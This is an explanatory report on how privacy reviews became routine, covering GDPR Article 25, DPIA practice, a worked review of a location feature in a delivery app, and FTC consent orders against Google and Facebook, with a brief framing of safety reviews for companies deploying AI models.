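# How privacy by design became routine engineering practice, and what that predicts for AI safety

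## What is privacy by design, and what would make it routine?

Privacy by design is the idea that the people who build a system should plan how to protect personal data when they make their first design decisions, instead of adding protection later. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, such as a name, a purchase or a trail of locations. The idea began among computer scientists in the 1980s. Privacy regulators took it up around 2010, and since May 2018 it has been a legal duty in the European Union, under Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

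Privacy used to be handled mostly through paperwork. A team built a product, and shortly before launch a lawyer wrote a privacy notice describing what it did with people's data. The notice did not change the product. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, wrote in 2018 that many organisations issued "long privacy policies covering any potential eventuality" and otherwise reacted to incidents to limit the damage to themselves (cited in Dewitte, in *The Many Shades of Impact Assessments* (2024)).

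A privacy review checks a new or changed product for risks to personal data before release. The engineers have to explain what data they collect and why, and a reviewer who is not satisfied with the answers can send them back to change the design. For example, a weather app that asked for each user's exact location might be changed to ask only for a city.

Over about thirty years, a good part of the software industry moved from privacy notices towards privacy reviews. How that happened, and whether the reviews protect anyone, bears on whether safety checks could become equally routine at companies that build products on other companies' AI models.

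### The idea before the law

In the 1960s, people in the building trades used the phrase "privacy by design" when they wrote about privacy in homes. *A Brief History of Data Protection by Design* (Dewitte, 2023) identifies David Chaum as the pioneer of privacy by design in computing. Chaum, a cryptographer, published methods for untraceable email and payments in the early 1980s.

Chaum's payment scheme is a very strict form of privacy by design. A customer's computer picks a serial number for a digital coin and disguises it mathematically. The bank signs the disguised number and takes the money from the customer's account. The customer then removes the disguise, which leaves the bank's signature on the real number. When a shop later deposits the coin, the bank can verify its signature but cannot tell which customer withdrew the coin. No rule is needed to stop the bank from tracking customers'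 purchases, because it never has the information to do so.

Computer security at the time mostly meant defending a system's owner against outside attackers and misbehaving users. Researchers working on "multilateral security" pointed out that the owner is also a source of risk, because the owner chooses the design. Kai Rannenberg, who developed the concept, wanted all parties to negotiate the design. That works only if users understand the system and operators give them real control over it.

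In 1995 the Dutch data protection authority and TNO, a Dutch research laboratory, wrote a report on "privacy-enhancing technologies" at the request of Ontario's privacy commissioner. Some writers credit that report with coining the term. But Dewitte points out that such techniques were by then well over a decade old, and that the report covered only those that separate a person's identity from their use of a system.

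A 1997 German law required online services to design their equipment to use as little personal data as possible, or none. A year later, a Canadian consultant, Peter Hope-Tindall, began using "privacy by design" for the process of building privacy protection into a system. His company later held a Canadian trademark on the phrase, which lapsed in 2019.

The person who made the idea famous was Ann Cavoukian, then Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner. In 2009 she launched seven "foundational principles", which, by her own account for Standards University, a website about technical standards, now exist in more than 40 languages. The headings below are hers, with a plain gloss on each:

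- Proactive not reactive: prevent the harm, and do not wait to repair it.
- Privacy as the default: a user who never opens the settings still gets the protection.
- Privacy embedded into design: protection is part of how the system works and no later addition.
- Full functionality: look for a design that serves both privacy and the product's purpose before trading one against the other.
- End-to-end lifecycle protection: look after the data from collection to deletion.
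- Visibility and transparency: let outsiders see what the system does.
- Respect for user privacy: put the user's interests first.

In October 2010 the world's privacy regulators met in Jerusalem and endorsed the principles. The International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners' *Resolution on Privacy by Design* (2010) opens by acknowledging that existing regulation and policy alone could not fully safeguard privacy, which is an unusual admission from regulators. They called on one another to promote the principles and write them into legislation. According to a press release from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, Cavoukian told the meeting that without action privacy would be gone by 2020. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, adopted privacy by design as one of its recommended practices.

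An engineer could agree with all seven principles and still not know how to apply them. They don't specify who checks the work or when. Two teams could build quite different systems and each sincerely claim to have followed the principles.

### What Article 25 requires

The GDPR turned privacy by design from a slogan into a legal obligation, which it calls "data protection by design and by default". Under Article 25(1), the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, must put in place "appropriate technical and organisational measures" that make the regulation's data protection principles effective in practice. It must do this both when it chooses its means of processing and during the processing itself. To decide which measures are appropriate, it weighs the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purposes of the processing, and the risks to people's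 rights.

Article 25 gives one example of a measure, pseudonymisation, which means replacing names and other identifiers with codes, and one example of a principle, data minimisation, which means collecting no more than the purpose needs. Article 25(2) adds that, unless the user chooses otherwise, the system should process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. In its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, says controllers should consider these duties early in planning, keep reviewing whether their measures work, and apply the duties to old systems as well as new ones.

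In 2009 the EU's privacy regulators asked for a duty that would bind the designers and producers of technology as well as the controllers who buy it, but the duty on designers and producers did not make it into the final law. Dewitte calls it an "inherently-flawed premise" that controllers always design the systems they use. His criticism fits modern software, since developers mostly assemble products from components that other firms wrote. The company that chooses a component is responsible for that choice, but the component's maker often falls outside Article 25.

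### Is Article 25 too vague to use?

Many legal scholars have thought Article 25 of the GDPR too vague. The bluntest is Ari Waldman, an American law professor, who argued in 2020 that the language is "so vague that the provision [is] rendered meaningless". He also complained that Article 25 repeats duties found elsewhere in the GDPR and does not faithfully reflect the literature on privacy by design. Before the law took effect, Lee Bygrave predicted in *Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2017) that Article 25's flaws would probably limit its influence on the development of information systems. He worried partly that legislators were writing in terms that the people who build systems could not easily use. That worry is fair, because Article 25 does not tell an engineer whether to keep server logs for a week or a year, or how to decide.

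Dewitte replies that Article 25 is easier to understand in light of its history. Its wording draws on four decades of technical work and earlier law, and the drafters meant it to work together with other provisions: the duty to demonstrate compliance, the duty to match measures to risk, the security rules, and the written impact assessment for high-risk uses. Read that way, Article 25 adds something of its own, mainly by requiring controllers to consider risk before they build. He concedes Waldman's point that the text departs from the literature but calls this "a feature, rather than a bug", arguing that a law with detailed technical instructions would quickly become outdated.

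Regulators' use of the article is a better test of it than its origins. For a 2024 paper, Dewitte reviewed 177 decisions by 26 authorities in 24 countries, from the GDPR's entry into force to the end of 2023. The most common failing was a missing or inadequate risk assessment, and many other decisions involved missing documentation. Some findings are concrete enough for an engineer to act on. Ireland's regulator held that a credit bureau had failed to show compliance because it kept no record of its code changes together with the results of the tests it should have run first. A media company in Finland lost customers' privacy requests for seven months after switching email providers, and the regulator said the company should have prepared test cases to run before and after the switch.

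But the same decisions also support the critics. Dewitte found that regulators cited Article 25 almost mechanically, without saying which part the company had broken, and rarely explained what it should have done instead. His defence therefore works better for lawyers than for engineers, because a court can learn from history what kind of duty this is, but a team can't use it to choose a design.

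The EU's highest court has since shown how specific the duty can become. In December 2025 it ruled on a Romanian classified-advertising site where an unknown person had posted a false advertisement presenting a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The site's owner, Russmedia, removed it within an hour of her request, but other sites had already copied it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026), the GDPR, including Article 25, requires such an operator to identify advertisements with sensitive data before they appear, identify the advertiser, and refuse unlawful advertisements. Russmedia's quick removal was therefore not enough. Seven years after Article 25 took effect, the ruling gave one kind of business a fairly definite design requirement. However, Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims,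 Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, observes that the ruling does not match existing industry practice and that nobody yet knows which technical measures would satisfy it.

Dewitte argues, with some support from the Court's reasoning on neighbouring articles, that Article 25 is a duty of diligence. On this reading, a bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach, and a controller can defend itself by showing that it assessed the risk and took reasonable steps. This gives a company good reason to build a process that it can show to a regulator, even when the article's vagueness leaves it unsure what the right design is.

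### Five signs of a routine

A process can be very loose, though. A company lawyer who reads product plans whenever a colleague remembers to send them is a process of a sort. For a review to count as routine, it should show five signs:

1. It starts automatically. Something in the normal course of work sets it off, such as an engineer filing a request to launch, so that it does not depend on anyone's conscience or memory.
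2. It asks standard questions, the same for every team.
3. It has a named reviewer, a person or role that must give an answer.
4. It can delay or change a release.
5. It leaves a written record.

The automatic start matters more now than it would have in 1995. Teams used to plan a product, build it and ship it, so a reviewer could tell when the design stage was. Many now change a running service every week or every day. Seda Gürses and Joris van Hoboken, two researchers whom Dewitte draws on, point out that the "beginning" of such a service is hard to establish, so a single check at the start would miss most of what users eventually get. The Finnish company lost emails because of this sort of change, a switch of supplier that nobody would have called a new product.

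The fourth sign is probably the hardest for companies to grant, because using it costs money immediately. Without it, a review can produce forms and job titles while every product ships as planned, a pattern known as symbolic compliance. Even when a review has all five signs, reviewers could ask the wrong questions or approve everything, so whether a review is routine and whether it protects people are separate questions. This report later applies the same five signs to privacy reviews and then to checks on AI.

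### Who is who when the product runs on an AI model

Suppose a pharmacy chain adds an assistant to its app to answer customers' questions about their medicines. The chain pays for access to an AI model from a model provider, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that develops a model and offers it to others. The chain is the deployer, which here means a company that puts into use a product or internal system built on another company's model.

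A privacy review of the assistant would cover how long the pharmacy chain keeps customers' questions and whether the model provider sees them. A safety review checks, before release and after material changes, whether an AI feature could harm its users or others. For the assistant, reviewers would check whether it ever tells someone to take a double dose after missing one, and how it responds when a customer writes that they have taken forty tablets. If the model provider replaces the model with a newer version, the chain would have to repeat these checks, because the results may change even though nobody at the chain has touched the app.

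EU law uses these words differently. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, calls a company the "provider" of an AI system if it develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The pharmacy chain would often be a provider in this sense, and the developer of the underlying model would be a provider of a general-purpose model. The Act's "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, such as a hospital that buys a finished assistant for its wards. In the broader sense used here, the hospital and the pharmacy chain are both deployers.

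## What happens in a privacy review?

Most privacy reviews begin with a form and end with a signed decision. In between, a reviewer finds out where the data will go, what could go wrong with it, and whether a less intrusive design would do the same job. Manning's *The Privacy Review Process*, a chapter of a handbook for engineers, explains that companies need a separate reviewer because the engineers who build a product don't always understand its privacy implications or have time to study them.

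Suppose a product team at a food-delivery company with two million customers in the EU wants to add a "near you" list to the app's home screen, showing nearby restaurants that the customer will probably like. The team plans to have the app record each phone's exact position every fifteen minutes, even while the app is closed, and to keep the positions for two years, which comes to about 70,000 for each customer. A model could then learn that a customer spends weekdays at her office and Sundays at her sister's, and have suitable restaurants ready before she opens the app.

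### The form

The review starts when the team submits its plans. USENIX's *Technical Privacy Review*, a practitioner's slides from a conference of the computing association USENIX, sets this at the design stage: product owners and engineers hand in their ordinary design documents, and the reviewers work from those, filling in part of the risk assessment for them. Other companies have a separate form. The delivery team's might look like this:

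| Question | The team's answer |
|---|---|
| What are you building? | A "near you" list of restaurants on the home screen |
| What personal data will you collect? | GPS position, accurate to about ten metres, every 15 minutes |
| Why do you need it? | To show nearby restaurants and predict where the customer will be at mealtimes |
| Does it link to a customer's account? | Yes |
| Who else will receive it? | Nobody outside the company |
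| How long will you keep it, and why? | Two years |
| How will customers know and agree? | The phone's standard location prompt |
| When do you want to launch? | 1 March |

The team has said how long it will keep the data but not why. It chose two years because an older database had that setting, and nobody had to give a reason until the form had a box for one. The team doesn't yet know that its answer "nobody outside the company" is wrong.

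### Sorting by risk

Reviewers can't spend a week on every change, so they might close a request to move a button in a minute and save the long reviews for features that could hurt someone. Some companies also split the work, so that lawyers check matters such as notice and consent while technical reviewers check what the system will do with the data.

In the EU, the sorting has a legal consequence. Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written risk assessment, before a company starts any use of personal data that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. France's regulator uses an older name for it in CNIL's *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA)*. Article 35(3) names three cases that call for one:

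- systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, leading to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them;
- large-scale use of specially protected data, such as health or religion, or of criminal records;
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area.

The "near you" feature doesn't fit any of these neatly. A poor restaurant suggestion is hardly a significant decision, location is not in itself a specially protected kind of data, and the case about public areas is easier to apply to street cameras than to phones. But the three cases are only examples, so the EU's privacy regulators published guidelines in 2017 with nine criteria for spotting other high-risk uses. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), a draft standard form, has them as tick boxes. In short, they are:

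1. evaluation or scoring of people, including predictions about their preferences or movements;
2. automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects;
3. systematic monitoring;
4. sensitive or highly personal data;
5. large scale;
6. matching or combining datasets;
7. data about vulnerable people, who may be unable to refuse easily;
8. innovative use of technology;
9. processing that in itself stops people from exercising a right or using a service.

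Under the 2017 guidelines, a use of data that meets two of the nine criteria usually needs a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), and meeting one can be enough. A company that considers the risk low even though its use of data meets two or more should write down its reasons for not doing a DPIA.

The delivery company's plan meets at least four of the criteria. It predicts where people will go, monitors them systematically, covers two million of them, and uses location data, which the guidelines treat as highly personal because tracking affects freedom of movement. The company clearly has to do a DPIA.

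### What a DPIA contains

Article 35 requires at least four parts: a description of the processing and its purposes, an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, an assessment of the risks to people, and the measures to address those risks. The company must also take advice from its data protection officer, an independent adviser that the GDPR requires some organisations to have. Where appropriate, it must ask the people affected for their views. If the risk would still be high with these measures in place, the company must consult the regulator before it starts the processing.

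The EDPB's template turns this into a long series of boxes to fill in. For each item of data, the company has to justify why it needs the item, who receives it and how long it keeps it. It must also record what it left out of the assessment and why, and if it did not consult the people affected, explain that too. Companies don't have to use the form and may assess risk by any method, according to the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026), but national regulators plan to adopt it as their only standard or as a model for their own versions. d.pia.lab, a research group in Brussels that studies impact assessments, welcomed the template as a step towards more consistent practice. Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB Publish Template DPIA* reports that the consultation closed in June 2026 and that the board then turned to the comments before adopting a final version.

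The EU is also rewriting parts of the GDPR, but the duty to carry out a DPIA has not changed since 2018. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position in October 2026, and negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects that in February.

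If the amendments pass, they seem likely to change how companies find out whether they need a DPIA, but not the duty itself. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft of its position, keeps the basic rule and replaces the separate national lists of high-risk uses with one list for the whole EU. A second list, of uses that don't need a DPIA, is now optional for regulators and would become compulsory. The draft also adds a common template and method. The main disagreement was over who decides. The Commission's proposal had the EDPB draft the lists and the Commission adopt them, whereas the Council's draft let the EDPB publish them itself. The EU's data protection authorities welcomed the plan for common lists, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. If location tracking appeared on such a list, the delivery company could skip counting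 criteria.

The June draft would also extend Article 25, which requires data protection by design, to "processors", companies that handle personal data on another company's behalf. That would partly address Dewitte's complaint that the law does not cover the firms whose components other companies build on.

### Following the data

The reviewer next asks an engineer to draw a data-flow diagram, a sketch with boxes for people, programs and databases, and with arrows for the data that moves between them. In the team's first version, positions go from the phone to the company's server, then into a database, then to the prediction model, and the finished list comes back to the phone.

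The reviewer picks one position and asks the engineer to trace it through the code. They find three more arrows to add to the diagram. The server logs every request, including the coordinates, and keeps the logs for thirteen months. Another company's analytics software, which the app uses to count screen views, also receives the coordinates. The customer-support tool shows everything in an account, so it would show each customer's latest positions to all four hundred support agents.

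The person who wrote "nobody outside the company" was being honest. She had never looked at the analytics code, which a different team had installed years earlier.

### Looking for threats

Once the diagram is done, the reviewer and the engineers look for ways the design could harm people, which security and privacy engineers call threat modelling. One well-known method for privacy is LINDDUN, developed by researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven. Its name is an acronym of seven kinds of privacy threat. The team goes through the data-flow diagram one box and one arrow at a time, asking whether each kind of threat could arise there. It writes down the threats that apply, ranks them, and chooses a measure to address each one that matters. This covers more threats than brainstorming, because a group that brainstorms will probably think only of hackers, and most of the seven kinds of threat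 don't require a hacker.

For the "near you" feature, the exercise would turn up something under every letter:

- Linking: joined together, thousands of positions show a customer's routine, including a weekly visit to a clinic.
- Identifying: deleting the customer's name doesn't help much, because the place where a phone spends every night is usually its owner's home.
- Non-repudiation: the history is evidence that a customer can't plausibly deny, for example in a divorce.
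- Detecting: a network operator can't read the app's encrypted messages but can see that the phone sends them, and so that the customer uses the app.
- Data disclosure: the analytics supplier receives coordinates it has no use for.
- Unawareness and unintervenability: customers who tap "allow" don't expect tracking while the app is closed, and they have no button to erase the history.
- Non-compliance: the company can't justify two years of storage.

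The team then has to rate each threat for likelihood and severity. The EDPB's template lets the company choose the scale, and two to five levels for each are common, according to the template. A popular shortcut is to multiply the two numbers, which can be badly misleading. On a scale of one to four, an unwanted notification that nearly every customer will get has a likelihood of 4 and a severity of 1, so it scores 4 × 1 = 4. A support agent looking up where his former partner now sleeps scores 1 × 4 = 4, but the two risks should not be treated as equal. According to a footnote in the template, if the harm could be extremely serious, a risk may be unacceptable however rarely the company expects it to happen.

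### Choosing a safer design

The obvious safeguards, encrypting the database and restricting who can open it, would help, but the company would still hold a detailed record of two million people's lives. The template has a box for evidence that the chosen design is the least intrusive one that works, including the alternatives considered, so the reviewer asks the team to compare a few designs.

| Design | Does the feature work? | What could still go wrong |
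|---|---|---|
| Exact position every 15 minutes, kept two years | Yes, with predictions | Reveals home, work and habits |
| Exact position while the app is open, kept 30 days | Yes, with weaker predictions | Evening orders still reveal the home |
| Position rounded to about a kilometre, while the app is open, kept 24 hours | Yes, without predictions | Reveals a rough picture of one day |
| Saved delivery address only | Not for customers away from home | Almost nothing new |

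The rounding is easy. A phone reports its latitude and longitude in degrees, such as 52.37021 north and 4.89517 east, a spot in central Amsterdam. Rounding each to two decimal places gives 52.37 and 4.90. At that latitude, the rounded position covers a rectangle about 1.1 kilometres by 700 metres, so the app would misplace the customer by at most about 650 metres. That hardly matters for choosing restaurants that deliver across several kilometres. The courier needs an exact address, but the customer types that in when she orders.

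Rounding would not be enough without the short retention period. Two years of rounded positions would still show which neighbourhood a customer sleeps in and which village she visits on Thursdays. In the countryside, a one-kilometre rectangle may contain only one farm.

The team objects that it would lose the predictions, which were the clever part. This is the main disagreement in the review, and filling out the form won't settle it, so the reviewer asks how much the predictions would help. Suppose the team checks past orders and finds that nine in ten went to an address the customer had already saved. Then the company would be tracking everybody around the clock to improve a guess about one order in ten. The team gives up the predictions and takes the third design, with the saved address as an option for customers who don't want to share their location at all.

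### The decision and the record

The most detailed public specification of what happens next is Part VII.E.2 of the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), which sets out how Facebook must review its products. The consent order settled charges that Facebook had broken an earlier privacy order, and imposed a $5 billion penalty.

Before it introduces any new or modified product, service or practice, Facebook must review the privacy risks, the safeguards against them, and whether it tells users enough and gets their consent where necessary. It must then record the safeguards and the decision. The order's examples of decisions are approval, approval on condition that the team adds safeguards or follows other recommendations, and rejection.

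If a product presents a material risk, Facebook must also write a fuller report, called a Privacy Review Statement. The order's examples of material risk include completely new products, material changes in how the company collects, uses or shares data, products for minors, and anything involving health, financial, biometric or similarly sensitive information. The statement has to cover five matters:

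1. what data the company will collect and how it will use, keep and share it;
2. what it will tell users and how, if at all, they will consent;
3. the risks;
4. the existing safeguards, and whether the product needs new ones;
5. any other known safeguards that the company did not adopt, such as collecting less data, with each reason for not adopting them.

The fifth is the most unusual and probably the most useful. An engineer who knows that rounded locations would work has to use them or explain in writing why not, whereas in an ordinary review a team can leave the better design unmentioned. Other people will read the explanation. Every quarter, the officers in charge of Facebook's privacy programme must send the chief executive and an outside assessor the statements, a summary of them, and a list of all the review decisions. The FTC can ask for a copy.

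The word "known" weakens the rule, because a team that never looked for a better design has nothing to explain. The rule works only if somebody, such as a reviewer with a threat model, looks for one first.

The order applies to every modification, while Article 35 requires a DPIA only for high-risk uses. The EDPB's DPIA template offers the same three decisions and a fourth that the order lacks, which is to consult the regulator when a company can't bring a high risk down but doesn't want to abandon the plan.

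The delivery company is not Facebook and the order does not bind it, but its record could use the same headings:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data and use | Position, rounded on the phone to about a kilometre, while the app is open. Used to sort the restaurant list. Kept 24 hours. No outside recipients. |
| Notice and consent | A screen before first use explains the feature and offers the saved address instead. |
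| Risks | Staff or an intruder could see a customer's rough movements over one day. |
| Safeguards | No coordinates in server logs, analytics or the support tool. Automatic deletion, with a weekly test. |
| Known safeguards not adopted | Saved address only: fails for customers who are travelling. Building the list on the phone: menus and opening hours change too often for the phone's copy to stay correct. |
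| Decision | Approved on condition that the deletion test passes and the analytics fix goes out first. Signed by the privacy reviewer and the head of product. |

The analytics fix takes two weeks, so the launch moves from 1 March to 15 March. The remaining risk is low enough that the company doesn't need to consult the regulator. If the team had proposed this version at the start, it might not have needed a DPIA. The company should keep the DPIA anyway, because it is the only record future engineers will have of why the feature stores so little.

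### When the feature changes

A review covers the feature as the team described it, but features change afterwards, so the process in the USENIX slides has four stages. After the design review, engineers build the feature and report any changes that affect privacy. At launch, reviewers confirm the safeguards and sign off the updated assessment. Testing continues once the feature is live.

Some changes are easy to spot. Suppose that in June the marketing team wants to send customers a discount whenever they walk past a partner restaurant. The app would have to collect exact locations while it is closed, which is most of what the review removed, and the company would be using them for a new purpose, so it has to reopen the assessment.

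Other changes are easy to miss. In September the company signs up pharmacies, and the "near you" list starts to include them. The code that handles location hasn't changed, but a request for nearby pharmacies at two in the morning may reveal something about a customer's health. The template calls for a new review when either the processing or the organisational or social context around it changes. An automatic trigger for new code would catch the discount but miss the pharmacies, so somebody has to remember that the feature exists.

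### What a checklist catches and what it misses

A standard form gets the delivery team and a privacy reviewer talking before launch. Without it, the team would have had no reason to contact the reviewer, who would not have known the feature was coming. The form also makes omissions easier to see, because an empty box next to "why?" is harder to overlook than a missing argument in a meeting. The reviewer can then send the form back without accusing anyone.

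The form is much less useful for checking whether the answers are true. The answer about outside recipients was complete and plausible but false, and only the tracing exercise exposed it. The USENIX slides describe the old way of doing privacy reviews as lots of spreadsheets and checklists and "not a lot of context", which fits the delivery team's form. A reviewer who had only the form would not have learnt about the support agents or that nine orders in ten go to a saved address, the facts that changed the design most.

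Companies also rate their own risks. FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks as low and was still fined under Article 35, according to Rijo (2026) in *DPIA*. A reviewer who sees low ratings has to ask how the team arrived at them, and most forms don't prompt that question.

The order of the boxes can matter too. In the EDPB's draft template, companies list their existing safeguards before they assess the risks, and add further ones afterwards. *One template to rule them all* (2026), a note by the law firm Reed Smith, warns that this split may make it harder to show that the risks drove the choice of safeguards. It could also lead an honest team to describe the protections it already has and then think mainly of the risks they cover. In that case, the delivery team would have listed encryption and access controls, found that these protected against hackers, and kept its two years of exact location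 data.

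## What did enforcement change inside companies?

Around 2000, an American company that was careless with its customers' data faced little legal risk. The United States had no general privacy statute, only separate laws for matters such as credit histories, school records and video rentals. The FTC filled part of the gap with a much older consumer law, Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". From the late 1990s it used Section 5 against companies that broke the promises in their own privacy notices, so a company could avoid much of the risk by promising very little.

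### Breach laws made failures public

State laws then gave companies a reason to care about the data itself. In 2003 California began to require companies to tell people when an intruder had obtained their personal information, and the other states followed over the next fifteen years. These laws mostly let companies decide how to protect data, but they make failures expensive and public. A shop that loses the records of 300,000 customers has to write to all of them, but it might have to write to only 50,000 if it had deleted the records of inactive customers the year before.

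*Privacy in Europe*, a 2013 study by Berkeley scholars Bamberger and Mulligan, lists the breach laws among the forces that made American companies take privacy seriously, along with the FTC, campaigners, the press and EU rules on sending data abroad. The GDPR later created a similar duty in Europe, requiring companies to report most breaches to a regulator. Regulators there received an average of 443 reports a day in the year to January 2026, up from 363 a year earlier, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). The Digital Omnibus would limit the duty to breaches that pose a high risk to people.

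Breach laws deal with intruders, though, and much of what a privacy review looks for involves no intruder. The American laws also generally exempt companies that encrypted the stolen data, so the food-delivery company could have satisfied them by encrypting its location records, without collecting less.

### Google and Facebook accept outside assessors

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice under Section 5. It can instead negotiate a consent order, a binding settlement in which the company accepts duties for years, and seek a fine if the company violates it.

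In October 2011 Google accepted such an order over Buzz, a social network it had added to Gmail the year before. The FTC charged that Google had broken its own privacy promises in launching Buzz. Google paid no fine, but the order was the first to require a comprehensive privacy programme. Google had to put named staff in charge, look for privacy risks in its products, set up controls against them, and have an outside professional assess the programme every two years for twenty years.

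In the summer of 2012, Facebook accepted a similar order that banned it from misrepresenting how far it protected or shared users' information and required it to run a programme reasonably designed to address privacy risks. Two of the world's largest collectors of personal data now had staff responsible for privacy, written controls and regular outside checks.

### Why the 2012 order did not stop Facebook

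Seven years later the FTC accused Facebook of breaking the order almost from the start. Outside developers could build apps on Facebook, such as quizzes and games. A person who installed one could give it her friends' information as well as her own, even if those friends had never heard of the app and let only their own friends see their profiles.

In May 2012 Facebook put a warning on its main privacy settings page that apps used by a person's friends could get that person's data. The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook removed the warning four months after the order became final and went on sharing the data. Users could stop the sharing only by finding a separate page of app settings. Facebook later launched two tools to help people manage their privacy, but neither mentioned that page. In April 2014 it announced that developers would lose access to friends' data, but the FTC alleged that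 some kept that access until at least June 2018.

By then the practice had become a scandal because Cambridge Analytica, a data firm that worked for political campaigns, had obtained information on millions of Facebook users through one developer's app. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to the $5 billion settlement without admitting or denying the FTC's charges.

The outside assessments of Facebook's privacy controls raised no alarm. PricewaterhouseCoopers reported in 2017 that the controls had worked effectively over the two years to February of that year. But Facebook had learned in December 2015, during that period, that an app developer had passed user data to Cambridge Analytica. An assessor who tests only the controls that a company describes can honestly pass all of them without asking what data an outside app can collect about a user. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order*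 (2020), which replaced the 2012 order, forbids assessors to rely primarily on management's assertions, so the FTC presumably thought that such reliance had been part of the problem.

Money probably mattered too. The FTC said that Facebook generally did not screen developers before giving them access to users' data, and that its response to developers who broke the rules often depended on whether it was profiting from them. If that is right, Facebook's programme lacked the fourth sign of a routine review, the power to delay or change a release, in the part of the business where using that power would have cost the most. The 2012 order may still have prevented other violations, but nobody can count the features that Facebook's staff quietly dropped.

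### What the 2019 order added

The $5 billion was almost twenty times the largest privacy penalty any authority had previously imposed. It equaled about a month of Facebook's revenue, which was $55.8 billion in 2018. Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the settlement, and the think tank New America criticized it in *FTC Announces Historic, Yet Insufficient, Settlement with Facebook for Privacy Violations* (2019).

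The rest of the settlement, which a federal judge approved in April 2020, may matter more. It required a review of every new or modified product and changed who is accountable for privacy at Facebook.

Facebook had to create a board committee of independent directors to oversee privacy, and the committee meets at least four times a year. It must approve the officers who run the privacy programme, and only it can remove them. Shareholders can dismiss a committee member for good-faith privacy work only with two-thirds of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controlled more than half of the votes but less than two-thirds, so he couldn't do this alone.

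Every quarter, Zuckerberg and the privacy officers must each certify to the FTC that the privacy programme complies with the order. Anyone who signs a false certificate can face civil and criminal penalties.

Facebook still chooses its own privacy assessor, but the board committee and the FTC must both approve the choice. The assessor has to do its own sampling and testing, list the evidence behind each finding, explain why that evidence is enough, and meet the board committee every quarter, partly without management in the room. The first assessment covers the programme's first 180 days, and later ones cover each two-year period after that for twenty years.

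The order also addresses the alleged favouritism towards profitable developers. Facebook must base a developer's punishment solely on the seriousness of the violation, the developer's record and the law. Each developer must certify once a year what it uses each type of data for, or lose access.

The chief executive's certificate is weaker than it looks, because the order doesn't require him to investigate. He relies only on what he personally knows, his staff's certificates, and summaries of the reviews and of serious incidents, so he can sign in good faith if bad news doesn't reach him. The staff certificates may be more useful, because a manager who has to sign one has a reason to ask her engineers awkward questions first.

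### The FTC tries to tighten the order

In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta, formerly Facebook, of failing to comply fully with the new order. According to The Record, the charges included misrepresenting how much private data app developers could access and misleading parents about how much control they had over whom their children talked to on Messenger Kids. The FTC also said the assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. Since the 2017 assessment had been favourable, this is at least some evidence that the stricter rules for assessors worked.

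The FTC proposed to stop Meta from making money from minors' data. It also wanted to bar the company from launching any new product or service until an outside assessor confirmed that its privacy programme had no weaknesses, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*.

Meta called the allegations meritless and went to court, where the two sides have argued over who may change the order. Meta argues that the FTC can't rewrite the settlement alone because a federal judge approved it. The government replies that Meta settled knowing that the law lets the FTC modify its own orders. Fortune (2024) reported that in March 2024 an appeals court refused to halt the FTC's proceeding while Meta pursued constitutional objections, and said that none was likely to succeed. In May 2025, in a separate appeal, the same court revived Meta's challenge to the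 FTC's authority, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025). Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* shows the two sides still arguing the point before a judge in November 2026. The FTC has not yet imposed the restrictions it proposed three and a half years ago.

### What Europe's fines were for

European regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Two law firms track GDPR fines. DLA Piper counts €7.1 billion from May 2018 to January 2026, about €1.2 billion of it in the last year. CMS's *Enforcement Tracker Report* (2026) counts just over €6 billion up to March 2026, with an average fine of about €2.28 million. The totals probably differ partly because DLA Piper includes UK fines and some French fines under other privacy laws, while CMS covers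 only fines that authorities in the EU and its close neighbours have announced. Some companies have also won appeals, which may reduce either total.

A few companies account for most of the value of the fines. Ireland's regulator, which oversees many American technology firms because their European headquarters are there, imposed €4.04 billion of the fines in DLA Piper's total. Nine of the ten largest fines were against big technology companies.

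We can learn little about product design from the largest fines. Meta's €1.2 billion fine in 2023, the biggest so far, was for sending Europeans' data to the United States, where Meta could not stop the authorities from getting access to it. Careful review of each new Facebook feature could not have solved this, because the problem lay in American surveillance law. The third largest, €530 million against TikTok in 2025, was for transfers to China. So the €7.1 billion in fines shows that European regulators are willing to punish large companies, but it is a poor measure of how hard the GDPR has pushed engineers towards safer designs.

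### What privacy officers and engineers told researchers

Researchers had to ask people inside companies what had changed. Bamberger and Mulligan first interviewed privacy officers at American companies, then interviewed and surveyed privacy officers, regulators and others in Germany, France and Spain. They published this work before the GDPR replaced those three countries' national privacy laws.

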